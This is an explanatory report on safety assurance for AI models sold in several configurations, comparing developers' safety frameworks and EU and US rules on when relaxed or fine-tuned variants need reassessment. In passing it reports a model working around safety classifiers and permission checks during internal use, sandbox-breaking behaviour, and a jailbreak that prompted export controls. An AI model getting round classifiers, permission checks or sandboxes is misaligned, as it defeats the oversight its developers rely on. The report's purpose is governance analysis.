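# Safety assurance for AI models deployed in many configurations

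## What a model configuration is and what assuring it means

Safety assurance means producing and maintaining justified confidence that a deployment is acceptably safe. This has become harder to define for AI models because developers now often offer one model in several forms at once: a public version with strict safeguards, looser versions for users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked, versions with extra training for specialised jobs, and versions connected to different tools. A safeguard here means any measure that reduces harmful use or behaviour, such as training the model to refuse certain requests or checking who holds an account. If a developer removes a safeguard, test results collected with it in place may no longer apply.

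Safety assurance applies to a configuration, which is one exact combination of model weights, system prompt, classifiers, fallback, tools, inference settings and access rules (all explained below). A variant is a configuration or specially trained version that a developer offers alongside its standard one. A relaxed variant has some safeguards loosened or removed, usually for vetted users.

### Two product families

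On 1 September 2026 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), they are two configurations of one large language model and have identical weights, the numbers fixed by training that determine how the model responds. Fable 5.1 is open to everyone and has extra safeguards that block risky tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of these for vetted people and organisations. They can have the biology safeguards lifted through a Life Sciences Verification Program, and Anthropic announced that a Cyber Verification Program would do the same for the cyber safeguards "in the near future". Any Claude Enterprise customer can also use Mythos 5.1 indirectly through Claude Security, a product that scans a codebase for vulnerabilities and suggests patches.

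OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access to GPT-5.5 that the company set up in May 2026. The default level had standard safeguards. Verified defenders could get GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber, which used the same weights but had classifiers that refused fewer of their requests. The third level, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was a model "primarily trained to be more permissive" on security tasks, and OpenAI did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. This wording most naturally means that GPT-5.5-Cyber is a fine-tuned version, one whose weights the developer changed by further training after finishing the main model.

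Both ranges have changed since. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), in October 2026 Anthropic merged its cyber programme with Project Glasswing, an earlier scheme for defenders of critical software, and divided the result into three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as malware analysis. Red Team Access adds authorised penetration testing. Specialized Access has the fewest blocks and is for organisations authorised to test systems like power grids. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next pair on 9 November, again one underlying model with two sets of safeguards.

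OpenAI's programme is now called Daybreak. Its Blue tier gives approved defenders general-purpose models with adjusted safeguards, and its Red tier gives them purpose-trained cyber models, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*. Since 5 November, all Red customers have been able to use GPT-5.6 Cyber, and a selected group has been able to use the newer GPT-6 Cyber, according to UA.News' *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber with Critical rating*, which cites Channel NewsAsia. OpenAI now lists GPT-5.5-Cyber access as "legacy" on its help site. TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber*, a software directory entry and a weak source for this date, gives 1 February 2027 as the retirement date for the preview version.

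### Why developers make variants

A defender and an attacker can send exactly the same request. In an example from OpenAI's announcement, a user asks for a working exploit for a published flaw in React Server Components, a piece of web software. Default GPT-5.5 refuses, and may offer a version scanner or detection rules instead. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access writes and documents the exploit. The user then asks the model to use the exploit to run a command on a live target. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access declines, while GPT-5.5-Cyber builds the attack workflow and confirms it against a test service.

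The wording of the first request doesn't show whether the person typing it wants to patch a server or break into one. Someone fixing a flaw often has to reproduce it first, and The Decoder's *OpenAI opens GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security researchers* uses this example to explain how ordinary filters obstruct legitimate work. Biology has the same problem. When Anthropic launched the earlier Fable 5 in June 2026, it pointed to the design of adeno-associated viruses, which carry gene therapies into cells, because the skill that improves a therapy could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

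A developer that uses one setting for everybody has to choose which users to serve badly. Anthropic chose to be strict with Fable 5, and reported that the model's safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. That average is a bit misleading as a measure of how much the safeguards affect users, since Anthropic also routed most biology and chemistry requests to a weaker model. A working biologist would notice the restrictions constantly, while a typical programmer rarely would.

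Better classifiers can reduce the problem without a new variant. Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing and says the safeguards are equally robust, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A developer can also remove a task from the restricted set, as Anthropic did when it let Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in source code at every access level. But better classifiers mostly help with harmless requests. When a request is useful to both attackers and defenders, the developer needs information from outside the conversation, which identity checks can provide, though imperfectly.

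### The parts that can differ

**Weights.** Developers save several snapshots of a model during training and release only the last. They also keep a helpful-only version, without harmlessness training, to measure what the model can do when it doesn't refuse.

A **system prompt** is standing text placed before the user's message. On claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, the safety instructions in the system prompt improved Mythos 5.1's handling of harmful requests. A business that uses the same weights through the API with its own prompt presumably doesn't get that improvement.

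A **classifier** is a separate model or probe that screens inputs, outputs or internal activations and can block or reroute a request. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* explains that in Claude Opus 5, a probe reads the model's internal activations on every request and sends anything suspicious to a second model, which evaluates the text. Developers can change what a classifier covers and how easily it is triggered. On one cyber benchmark, for example, Opus 5.5's safeguards stopped every trial run without programme access but none run under Red Team Access.

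**Fallback** means passing a flagged request to a different, usually less capable, model. Fable 5.2 sends blocked cyber requests to Opus 4.8 and blocked biology requests to Opus 5. A biologist using Fable 5.2 therefore often reads answers from Opus 5, and Fable's safety depends partly on Opus's.

**Tools.** Tools include search, code execution and file access. The scaffold is the software around them that splits tasks, calls tools and feeds results back. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, given protein-design tools and no human help, matched or beat skilled human operators. Tools also interact with other parts of the configuration. Opus 5's checks extend to files, search results and connected tools, so connecting a new tool changes what the classifiers have to screen.

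**Inference settings** include how much reasoning effort the model spends on a task and whether it runs in a faster mode. Most scores in the results table on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* come from each model's highest available effort, but a customer may select a lower one.

**Access rules and logging.** Access rules set who may use the configuration and for what. Logging belongs with them because developers can set it separately for each customer. Mythos models have 30-day data retention by default, but eligible Cyber Verification Program customers who already had zero retention can keep it for now. Two customers can therefore use the same Mythos 5.2 model and leave very different records for later investigations.

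These parts can change while the product name stays the same. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 soon after launch and brought it back by 1 July with a new classifier, so the June and July versions were different configurations. According to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, the classifier blocks "in over 99% of cases" the jailbreak (a technique for getting round safeguards) that had prompted US export controls.

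One name can also cover two configurations on the same day. In its June announcement, Anthropic used "Mythos 5" both for a version with the cyber safeguards lifted and for a planned version with the biology and chemistry safeguards lifted but the cyber ones still on. In the system card for the 5.1 pair, Anthropic writes in one place that Mythos 5.1 relaxes certain safeguards and in another that it "has no safeguards". The second phrase can't mean that the model had no refusal training, because refusals lowered its scores on some of the biology tests, and Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only snapshot for those. It probably means that the domain classifiers were off during testing. A reader who needs to know which safeguards apply to a given customer would have to ask.

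### Evaluation, safety case and monitoring

An evaluation tests what a system does under stated conditions. When an evaluation measures capability, the tester wants to see what the system can do without interference from safeguards. Other evaluations measure how many harmful requests the safeguards catch, or how much effort it takes to bypass them, so the safeguards must be on and configured as they will be for users. In either case, the evaluation has to establish a fact about a particular configuration, but it can't by itself establish that releasing the system is acceptable.

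That is the job of a safety case: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. It has to connect the test results to the conclusion and make explicit the assumptions in between. Anthropic's reasoning about biological weapons in the 5.1 system card has this shape in miniature:

- The company treats the model, conservatively, as able to give significant help to someone with basic technical training who wants to make a known weapon.
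- It applies real-time classifiers, access controls over who is exempt from them, a bug bounty, rapid responses to jailbreaks, and security against theft of the weights.
- It concludes that catastrophic risk in this category is low but not negligible.

The evidence needed for a safety argument depends on the user, even when the weights and the developer's intended conclusion are the same. For a member of the public on Fable 5.1, the argument relies mostly on the classifiers. For a biologist who is exempt from those classifiers, it has to rely mostly on the vetting, and evidence that the classifiers resist jailbreaks is irrelevant.

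Monitoring means observing a system in use. It has to establish that the assumptions in the safety case still hold and catch behaviour that the tests missed. While monitoring its internal use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A lack of alerts is reassuring only if the monitoring would have detected a problem, so retention and logging are part of what a developer is assuring.

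### Possible, live and tested configurations

The number of configurations grows by multiplication. Take an invented developer with a modest range:

| Part | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | main model; version fine-tuned for security work | 2 |
| Classifier level | strict; intermediate; loose | 3 |
| System prompt | chat assistant; coding agent | 2 |
| Tool set | search only; search and code execution | 2 |

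That gives 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 24 configurations, with fallback, inference settings and access rules held fixed. A fourth classifier level would add 8 more. Letting users choose between two effort settings would instead double the original 24 to 48. Anthropic's cyber programme has three tiers, and its product page lists four current models that security teams can apply to use. If every tier applied to every model, there would be twelve combinations, not counting differences in prompts or tools.

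These 24 are the *possible* configurations. The *live* ones are those that some user can reach. If the developer offers the main model only at the strict and intermediate levels, and the fine-tuned version only at the loose level, then 12 configurations are live, 8 of the main model and 4 of the fine-tuned version. The other 12 need no assurance for release today, though a change of settings alone could make one of them live.

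The *tested* configurations are a third set. Suppose the developer has tested the main model at the strict level with every prompt and tool set, and the fine-tuned version with only the coding prompt. Those tests cover 4 configurations of the main model and 2 of the fine-tuned version, which leaves 6 live configurations that nobody has tested directly. Any claim about those 6 relies on proxy evidence, meaning results from one configuration used to support a claim about another.

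Evaluators also test configurations that no customer will use. A helpful-only version, for example, isn't among the 24. When Anthropic measured Fable 5's cyber safeguards for the June launch, it ran the model in a mode that blocked flagged requests outright, although the public version passed them to Opus 4.8. The blogger thezvi points out in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR, an independent evaluator, tested an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. Testing a stronger model is a cautious way to estimate an upper limit on research ability. The same results would be much weaker evidence about how often the released model misbehaves, since a less capable model doesn't necessarily behave better.

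## Whether developers' safety frameworks treat a variant as a new system

A developer with twelve live configurations has to decide which need their own assessment. Large AI companies publish safety frameworks that guide this sort of decision. These frameworks set out which severe risks a company tests for and what it will do when a model becomes capable enough to cause them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve such frameworks. For variants, the important part of a framework is its reassessment triggers, the stated changes that require a developer to repeat all or part of its safety assessment.

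OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all reassess a model when it becomes notably more capable. OpenAI also does so after some changes in how it deploys an existing model. But OpenAI's framework, DeepMind's framework and Anthropic's main policy have no specific rule for switching off a classifier for selected customers. Someone at the company has to decide whether the change is "significant" or "noteworthy", with little guidance from these documents.

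### Which versions apply

The discussion of OpenAI below concerns version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025. In May 2026 the company published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit California's and the EU's legal requirements. OpenAI (2026) wrote then that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. In August 2026 it announced a revision, so a different text may apply to later decisions.

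Anthropic has two safety frameworks. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), or RSP, is voluntary. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and was the fifth version that year. Anthropic uses the second, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet legal requirements, as it explained in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025).

The two documents cover different risks, which matters a lot for cyber variants. The compliance framework covers cyber offence, but the RSP's table of thresholds has no entry for cyber. The table covers chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research and development.

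METR lists version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which came out in September 2025. The list may be missing a newer version, since it still shows version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026.

### What each company assesses

**OpenAI** applies version 2 of its safety framework to new or updated deployments that could plausibly reach one of its capability thresholds, unless an existing Safeguards Report already covers the resulting risks. That report describes the protections around a model and how well they work. A separate Capabilities Report describes what the model can do.

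OpenAI's safety framework covers new frontier models and agents that substantially advance what AI can do. It also covers significant changes to the deployment conditions of an existing model, if the existing reports no longer reasonably apply. Its examples are allowing fine-tuning, releasing the weights and adding significant new features. Loosening a classifier that the Safeguards Report relied on also fits the description well, though it isn't among the examples. A powerful new tool could count as a significant new feature.

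OpenAI handles extra inference compute (more computation spent on each answer) mostly by aiming to test a model at its most capable settings, with good scaffolds and almost no safety refusals. If it does this well, a customer who turns up the effort setting shouldn't get abilities that the tests missed. OpenAI's use of GPT-5.5 results for GPT-5.5 Pro depends on a similar assumption.

An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. The chief executive or an appointee makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees the process. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI planned to publish both kinds of report with each new model launch, so it is unclear what it would publish when a looser variant appears months after the main model.

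**Anthropic's RSP** is about models. Anthropic must publish an analysis outside its normal schedule in two situations:

- It publicly deploys a model that is significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public.
- It determines that a model in internal use could pose misalignment or automated-research risks well beyond those it has already analysed. It then has 30 days to publish.

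A relaxed variant with the same weights would rarely meet the capability test. The RSP also doesn't treat fine-tuning access, new tools or extra inference compute as triggers on their own. They could matter if they led Anthropic to judge the model significantly more capable, but the policy doesn't specify which tools or settings the comparison should assume.

A separate requirement covers loosened safeguards. Once Anthropic has described a safeguard in a published report, it must either keep to that description or track and report noteworthy changes, generally in the next report. It can therefore report a change after making it. It must also make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase risk.

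Older versions of the RSP had more specific rules. From October 2024, Anthropic had to carry out a comprehensive assessment after either a fourfold increase in effective compute (training computation adjusted for better algorithms) or six months of accumulated improvements made after the main training. Small changes could therefore add up until they required a new assessment.

The 2024 version also required general-access systems to pass intensive red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the safeguards. For sufficiently trusted users, Anthropic required access controls and monitoring instead. In a non-binding plan published at the same time and still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), the company called vetting a "compensating control" for adjusted safeguards. It planned to judge partners on their trustworthiness and whether their use was beneficial. The current RSP no longer has the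 general rule for trusted users, but its biology plans still mention exemptions for them.

The Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated member of staff, approves relevant deployment decisions and settles questions of interpretation.

**Google DeepMind** also assesses models, using thresholds called Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company did nothing to reduce it. Under version 3.0 of its framework, DeepMind assesses a new frontier model before its first external deployment. It reassesses later versions if they have, roughly, meaningful new capabilities or a material improvement in performance. Fine-tuning, tools and extra inference compute therefore matter mainly through their effect on capability.

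Once a model reaches a CCL, DeepMind needs a safety case before deploying it externally, and its governance bodies review material updates to that case. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) notes that the misuse thresholds are qualitative, and that DeepMind expects them to change through "ongoing analysis" but does not give details. An outsider would struggle to tell exactly when a fine-tuned version had crossed a threshold.

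| | OpenAI, version 2 | Anthropic's RSP, version 3.4 | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of assessment | Deployment | Model | Model and its later versions |
| Capability trigger | Could plausibly reach a threshold that existing reports don't cover | Significantly more capable than every model already analysed in public | New frontier model, or a later version with materially greater capability |
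| Loosened safeguards | Covered if existing reports no longer reasonably apply | Anthropic reports noteworthy changes, generally in the next report | Review if the change materially alters a safety case |
| Fine-tuning access | An explicit example | No separate trigger | Depends on capability |
| New tools | Covered if they are significant new features | No separate trigger | Depends on capability |
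| More inference compute | No explicit trigger; tests use the most capable settings | No separate trigger | Depends on capability |
| Who decides | Chief executive or delegate, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group | Responsible Scaling Officer; chief executive also approves Risk Reports | Corporate governance bodies |
| What outsiders get | Capabilities and Safeguards Reports with model launches | Risk Reports every 3–6 months, and a system card with each release | DeepMind aims to tell governments about serious unmitigated risks |

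### Risk reports and system cards

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its publicly deployed models together, plus internal models that pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones. The report describes the threats, the models' capabilities, the safeguards and the remaining risk. With each model release, Anthropic also publishes a system card that explains whether and how the new model changes the latest Risk Report.

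The August 2026 report covered Anthropic's models and actions up to 15 July, so it didn't include Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which came out later. In the system card for the two releases, Anthropic concluded that the new model had somewhat stronger covert abilities but didn't raise the risk from misalignment above the "low" level in the August report. It also found that the model's ability to do AI research was comparable to Mythos 5's, so the report's conclusion on AI research still held.

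Anthropic doesn't have to explain its whole security and monitoring system every time it releases a model, and the RSP lets it analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping. Grouping two configurations with identical weights is much easier to justify for capability testing than for an argument about misuse, because one has safeguards that the other lacks.

Anthropic may also leave out some high-effort tests for models that "do not push the frontier", such as uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. The company reasons that such tests are unlikely to change the risk assessment. This is quite convincing for a relaxed variant with unchanged weights, because removing a classifier doesn't add to the model's knowledge of biology, provided that the original trials used a version that rarely refused.

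The exception is harder to apply to a fine-tuned version, which may be behind the frontier in general but ahead of it in one specialised area. Even for ordinary releases, the frontier can be difficult to locate. On Anthropic's index of general capability, Mythos 5.1 scored 161.98 and Opus 5 scored 160.73, with heavily overlapping error ranges. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 at diagnosing real engineering problems inside Anthropic. On a virology test, it scored 0.58, between Opus 5's 0.55 and Mythos 5's 0.59. The exception therefore depends on the choice of measure, and a developer that wanted to skip a test could find a measure on which its new model didn't advance the frontier.

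Anthropic also skipped its automated AI research tasks for Mythos 5.1, but for a different reason. Recent models had already beaten the highest human scores on many of them, so the company no longer gave the results much weight. Because the tests had become uninformative, the decision to skip them is little evidence of whether the model was safe enough to go without them.

The arrangement's main weakness for variants is timing, because system cards accompany model releases and safeguards may change between releases. Suppose Anthropic had loosened a classifier on 16 July 2026, the day after the August report's coverage ended. That report came out on 14 August, and the next is due within six months, by mid-February 2027. The change might not appear in a Risk Report for about seven months, though Anthropic could announce it sooner. The blogger Zvi (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that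 the usual one-month gap between coverage and publication now "seems like quite a while".

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report, then send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. The board and the trust have to approve the report only if Anthropic's case for proceeding relies heavily on risks that other developers already create. External review is required only when a report covers models past the automated-research threshold and has significant redactions, or when the trust requests it. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomes the added transparency but points out that the reports still rely largely on self-reporting.

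### The cyber classifier and 500 vetted firms

Suppose a developer switches off a model's cyber classifier for 500 firms, after checking who they are and why they want access, and leaves it on for everyone else. The weights stay the same, and the model has already passed any relevant threshold for cybersecurity capability.

Under OpenAI's version 2, the Capabilities Report should remain usable, because OpenAI aims to measure capability without much interference from safeguards. But if the Safeguards Report's argument was that the classifier made serious misuse unlikely, that argument no longer works for the 500 firms. OpenAI would then need a report explaining why vetting, monitoring and the remaining safeguards are enough. It could do this without restoring the classifier, because version 2 allows trust-based access as a possible safeguard.

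OpenAI might also have covered a trusted tier in its original report, in which case it could reasonably decide that nothing new was needed. But suppose that report assumed 20 firms and the tier later grew to 500. Version 2 sets no threshold at which growth in a tier becomes a significant change, so whether the original argument still applies is a matter of judgement. If each firm gave access to 40 engineers, the tier would contain 20,000 people, most of whom OpenAI may never have checked individually.

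Even if OpenAI decides to reassess, it isn't clear how strong the new argument has to be. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says that the sections on safeguards generally don't mention a level of assurance, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". That seems a bit harsh for this example, since requiring any justification for the change has some value. But two reviewers could follow version 2 faithfully and accept very different amounts of evidence.

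Anthropic's RSP requires less in this case. It doesn't require an off-cycle analysis, because the model hasn't become more capable, or a system card, because no new model is being released. The RSP also has no cyber threshold. If an earlier Risk Report described the classifier as a safeguard, Anthropic would have to report a noteworthy change and try hard to avoid a significant increase in risk. The deployment would need the Responsible Scaling Officer's approval if it counted as a "relevant" decision. The officer also reviews major contracts, but 500 standard agreements might not include any.

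For a biology classifier, the RSP commits Anthropic to keeping its protections at least as robust over time, and those protections explicitly include controls on which trusted users get exemptions. For a cyber classifier, the Frontier Compliance Framework is more relevant. Anthropic's announcement of that framework describes capability tiers and an approach to mitigations, but gives no rule for how many customers can have a safeguard removed before the company must reassess the deployment.

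Under version 3.0 of DeepMind's framework, the switch wouldn't meet the test of new capabilities or better performance. But if the model had reached the cyber CCL, DeepMind would already have a safety case for deploying it. Removing a classifier that the case relied on looks like a material change, so the revised case should go to the relevant governance body. If the original case treated vetted access as a separate argument, DeepMind could decide that the change wasn't material. If the model were below the CCL, there might be no safety case to update.

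In this example, OpenAI has the clearest duty to reassess. DeepMind probably has one if its safety case relied on the classifier, and Anthropic's duty under the RSP is mainly to report. But a company can do much more than its framework requires, so OpenAI would not necessarily be the most careful in practice. Anthropic, for example, expanded Mythos 5.1's biology safeguards even though it judged that the model hadn't crossed the threshold for novel weapons.

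### Whether to watch capability or safeguards

The first argument for tying triggers to capability is that it avoids repeating work. Expert red-teaming and uplift trials take a lot of effort, and their results apply to every configuration with the same weights and no important new tools. The hypothetical developer in the previous section had 12 live configurations but only two sets of weights. It would need two capability assessments if only a change of weights triggered one, but 12 if every difference did, and doing 12 would probably lower the quality of each.

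Anthropic's first policy required an assessment every three months. The company found that this pushed teams towards frequent testing when they could have been improving their methods, and it once finished an assessment three days late. It extended the interval to six months in 2024. This is Anthropic's own account of why it relaxed its rule, so it deserves some caution, but there is a real trade-off between testing often and improving the methods.

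A safeguard trigger could also delay fixes. Developers update classifiers when someone finds a new jailbreak. If each update needed a full review, a flawed classifier might stay in use after the developer knew how to fix it.

The case for safeguard triggers is that safeguards keep the risk down once a model has passed a dangerous threshold. OpenAI similarly predicted in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that safety would "increasingly depend" on real-world safeguards as models improved. Anthropic says in the 5.1 system card that it may spend less time on whether a model has crossed a threshold when the matching safeguards are already in place. That's sensible, but the safety conclusion then depends more on those safeguards, so removing one could change the risk more than a modest gain in capability would.

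A rule triggered only by increased capability can miss a large amount of activity. Anthropic's August Risk Report disclosed that contractors had exchanged 133 million messages with its models over eleven months while the biological weapons filters were off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Turning off the filters didn't make any model more capable, so such a rule would not have applied. The number measures exposure and doesn't show that any contractor did something dangerous. But an unfiltered deployment of that size deserves its own safety argument, even if the model's weights haven't changed.

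These two arguments are compatible because they concern different evidence. When the weights or tools change, the developer should ask whether its capability results still apply. When it loosens a safeguard, it can usually keep those results and redo only the argument about misuse. OpenAI's separate reports make this fairly easy. In the invented example, the 12 live configurations contain only three combinations of weights and classifier level: the main model at strict, the main model at intermediate, and the fine-tuned version at loose. Making three safeguard arguments is much less work than doing 12 full assessments, although some prompts and tools will need extra checks.

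New evidence can also justify reassessment when neither the model nor its safeguards have changed. Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in August because recent incidents involving existing models during cyber evaluations had made it less certain.

A safeguard trigger probably has to treat loosening differently from tightening, or developers will have a reason to put off improvements. But it isn't always obvious whether a change loosens or tightens a safeguard. Blocks fell from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, which reflects a more accurate classifier if Anthropic is right that the safeguards are equally robust. But if the classifier is also missing more attacks, Anthropic has loosened a safeguard for every user without creating a new tier. The drop in blocks is the same either way, so the developer has to test the new classifier against real attack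 attempts to tell whether the trigger applies.

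## When the law requires a variant to be assessed again

Developers decide in their own safety frameworks when to reassess a model, but the EU, California and New York now also require reassessment by law in some cases. In the EU, switching off a classifier that a developer's safety argument relied on probably requires a new assessment before the change goes live. It is unclear whether California and New York would require one, because their laws apply to "substantially modified" models and largely leave developers to decide what that means.

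### How the EU Code treats versions

The EU's AI Act gives providers of the most capable general-purpose models, known as models with systemic risk, the extra duty to assess and reduce risks such as large-scale cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. A provider is, roughly, the company that develops a model and offers it under its own name. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk once its training has used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP), a count of the arithmetic involved.

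The Act states these duties briefly, and *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, explains in much more detail how a company can meet them. The Code is voluntary, and companies may show compliance in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025.

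Under the Code's glossary, one model can have many versions, which may differ in fine-tuning, tools or safeguards. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 would therefore be two versions of one model. A developer assessing risk has to consider all the versions that contribute to it, including the most advanced ones, their counterparts with few or no safeguards, and any that are widely used. This means it can't assess only the public version if it also gives another to vetted firms.

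Before putting a model on the market, the developer writes a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies. For variants, the most relevant contents are:

- a description of each version that the developer offers or uses, and how the versions differ in safeguards and risk
- a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margin
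- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would stop holding
- test results, with a comparison of scores across versions
- a comparison of the risk with safeguards on and the risk when testers draw out everything the model can do
- the safeguards and their limitations
- the system prompt.

"Use" includes the developer's own use, so the report also has to describe internal versions. This seems to include a version with its biological weapons filters off that only contractors can access.

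The list of conditions lets a developer specify precisely which changes would be a reason to update its report. For example, the developer could state that its argument assumes the cyber classifier is on for everyone except 50 approved organisations. Exempting a 51st would then be a reason to update the report. If the developer wrote only that its safeguards must "remain effective", it would be much harder for an outsider to show that the condition had failed.

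### Changes that require an update

A developer must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. Samwald and colleagues give five examples:

- One of the conditions listed in the report has occurred.
- The model's capabilities, its tendencies or what it has access to have changed materially, for instance through further training, new tools or more inference compute.
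- People are using the model, or building it into other systems, in materially different ways.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
- New findings suggest that the earlier risk assessment was materially inaccurate.

A change of classifier isn't among these examples, but the list isn't exhaustive, and a justification that relied on the classifier would no longer hold for the 500 vetted firms described earlier. The Code also lists the release strategy, the number of users and the model's configuration as possible sources of risk.

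The timing depends on what caused the update. A developer that discovers a problem has "a reasonable amount of time" to complete the new report, but one that deliberately changes the model must finish both the new assessment and the report before offering the change on the market. Switching off a classifier probably counts as changing "the model", although one could argue that it doesn't because a classifier is separate software. The glossary counts different safeguards as a difference between versions, and under the Code, readers should interpret its terms in light of its aim of assessing and reducing risk. On that reading, the Code is stricter than Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, under which the company can report a loosened safeguard afterwards.

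The new assessment may be fairly small, because the Code doesn't require developers to repeat the parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate. For the 500 firms, the developer could keep its capability results and redo only the argument about misuse.

The developer could also avoid an update by describing and justifying the trusted tier in its first report, much as medical-device makers can agree some future changes with a regulator in advance. This works only while the tier resembles the description. The Code separately requires lighter tests at trigger points that the developer chooses, and lists user access as one possible basis for them. A developer could test again each time the number of firms in the tier doubles, which would catch growth from 20 firms to 500.

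Tightening a classifier doesn't normally undermine a safety argument, so a fix for a new jailbreak wouldn't have to wait for a new report.

For its most capable models, a developer also has to send an updated report at least every six months, unless the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed. That exception doesn't mention safeguards, so a developer that had loosened only a classifier might claim it. The main trigger would still apply, but if the developer had wrongly decided that the change was immaterial, the six-month deadline might not expose the mistake. The Code requires developers to keep track of key decisions so that they can show them to the AI Office on request, and these should include a decision not to update.

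### Models that are "similarly safe or safer"

The Code gives lighter treatment to a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed, called the safe reference model. The developer makes this comparison separately for each risk. A model can serve as the reference if it meets three conditions:

1. It was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025, or it has been through the full assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has its Model Report.
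2. The developer knows enough about it, which the Code assumes for the developer's own models.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

The new model then has to meet three more:

1. The developer doesn't foresee any materially different way for the harm to happen.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference on all the relevant light-weight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. The developer can disregard small gains that don't materially increase the risk.
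3. No known difference between the two, including a difference in safeguards, could foreseeably lead to a material increase in risk, and there are no other reasonable grounds to expect one.

The developer must leave a safety margin wide enough to cover uncertainty in the last two. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

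The developer of a model with this status doesn't have to use independent outside evaluators before release, give outsiders free access for later research on that risk, or publish a summary of the Model Report. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the six-monthly updates stop too. The developer still has to write a Model Report and justify the status in it.

Suppose a developer wants this status for a relaxed cyber variant, using the strict public version as the reference, and both have the same weights. For such comparisons, "model" in the Code means a single version, so the developer can't average the two.

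**The benchmark condition** is easy to meet if the developer tests properly. The Code requires testers to minimise the risk of underestimating what a model can do, so they should disable refusals and classifiers during testing. Identical weights should then get about the same scores. If the classifiers stayed on, they would block the strict version on dangerous tasks, and it would score far lower. The relaxed variant would then fail the comparison even though its underlying abilities were no greater.

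**The condition on new ways for harm to happen** is harder to apply. An attacker has to get past the classifier in the strict version, but with the relaxed variant they could instead steal an approved firm's account or already work at one. Those routes to a cyberattack are materially different unless the original assessment covered something like them.

**The condition on safeguards** is the hardest to meet. A missing cyber classifier is a known difference that could foreseeably increase cyber risk. The developer could argue that the relaxed variant has a replacement safeguard, because the Code counts limiting access to vetted users as one. It would then need good evidence that vetting, account security and monitoring make up for the missing classifier. Collecting that evidence would take much of the work of a fresh assessment.

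So a variant with the same weights and weaker safeguards could in principle qualify as similarly safe, but probably not for the risk that the missing safeguard addressed. It could more easily qualify for other risks. For example, if the developer removed only the cyber classifier, the variant might still qualify for biological weapons risk.

A full assessment of the relaxed variant also doesn't prove that the public version is safer, even though the public version has an extra classifier. The developer may have accepted the relaxed variant's risk because only 500 vetted firms could use it. A public version could reach millions of people, including many who would never pass the vetting.

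### Later training and other companies' changes

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a fine-tuned version as the same model if the original provider made it, even though its weights are different. A model's lifecycle starts with the large pre-training run, the main training that builds its general abilities, and includes anything the provider later does to that model, before or after release. This would cover a permissive cyber version such as GPT-5.5-Cyber if OpenAI built it on GPT-5.5. The guidelines don't bind providers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

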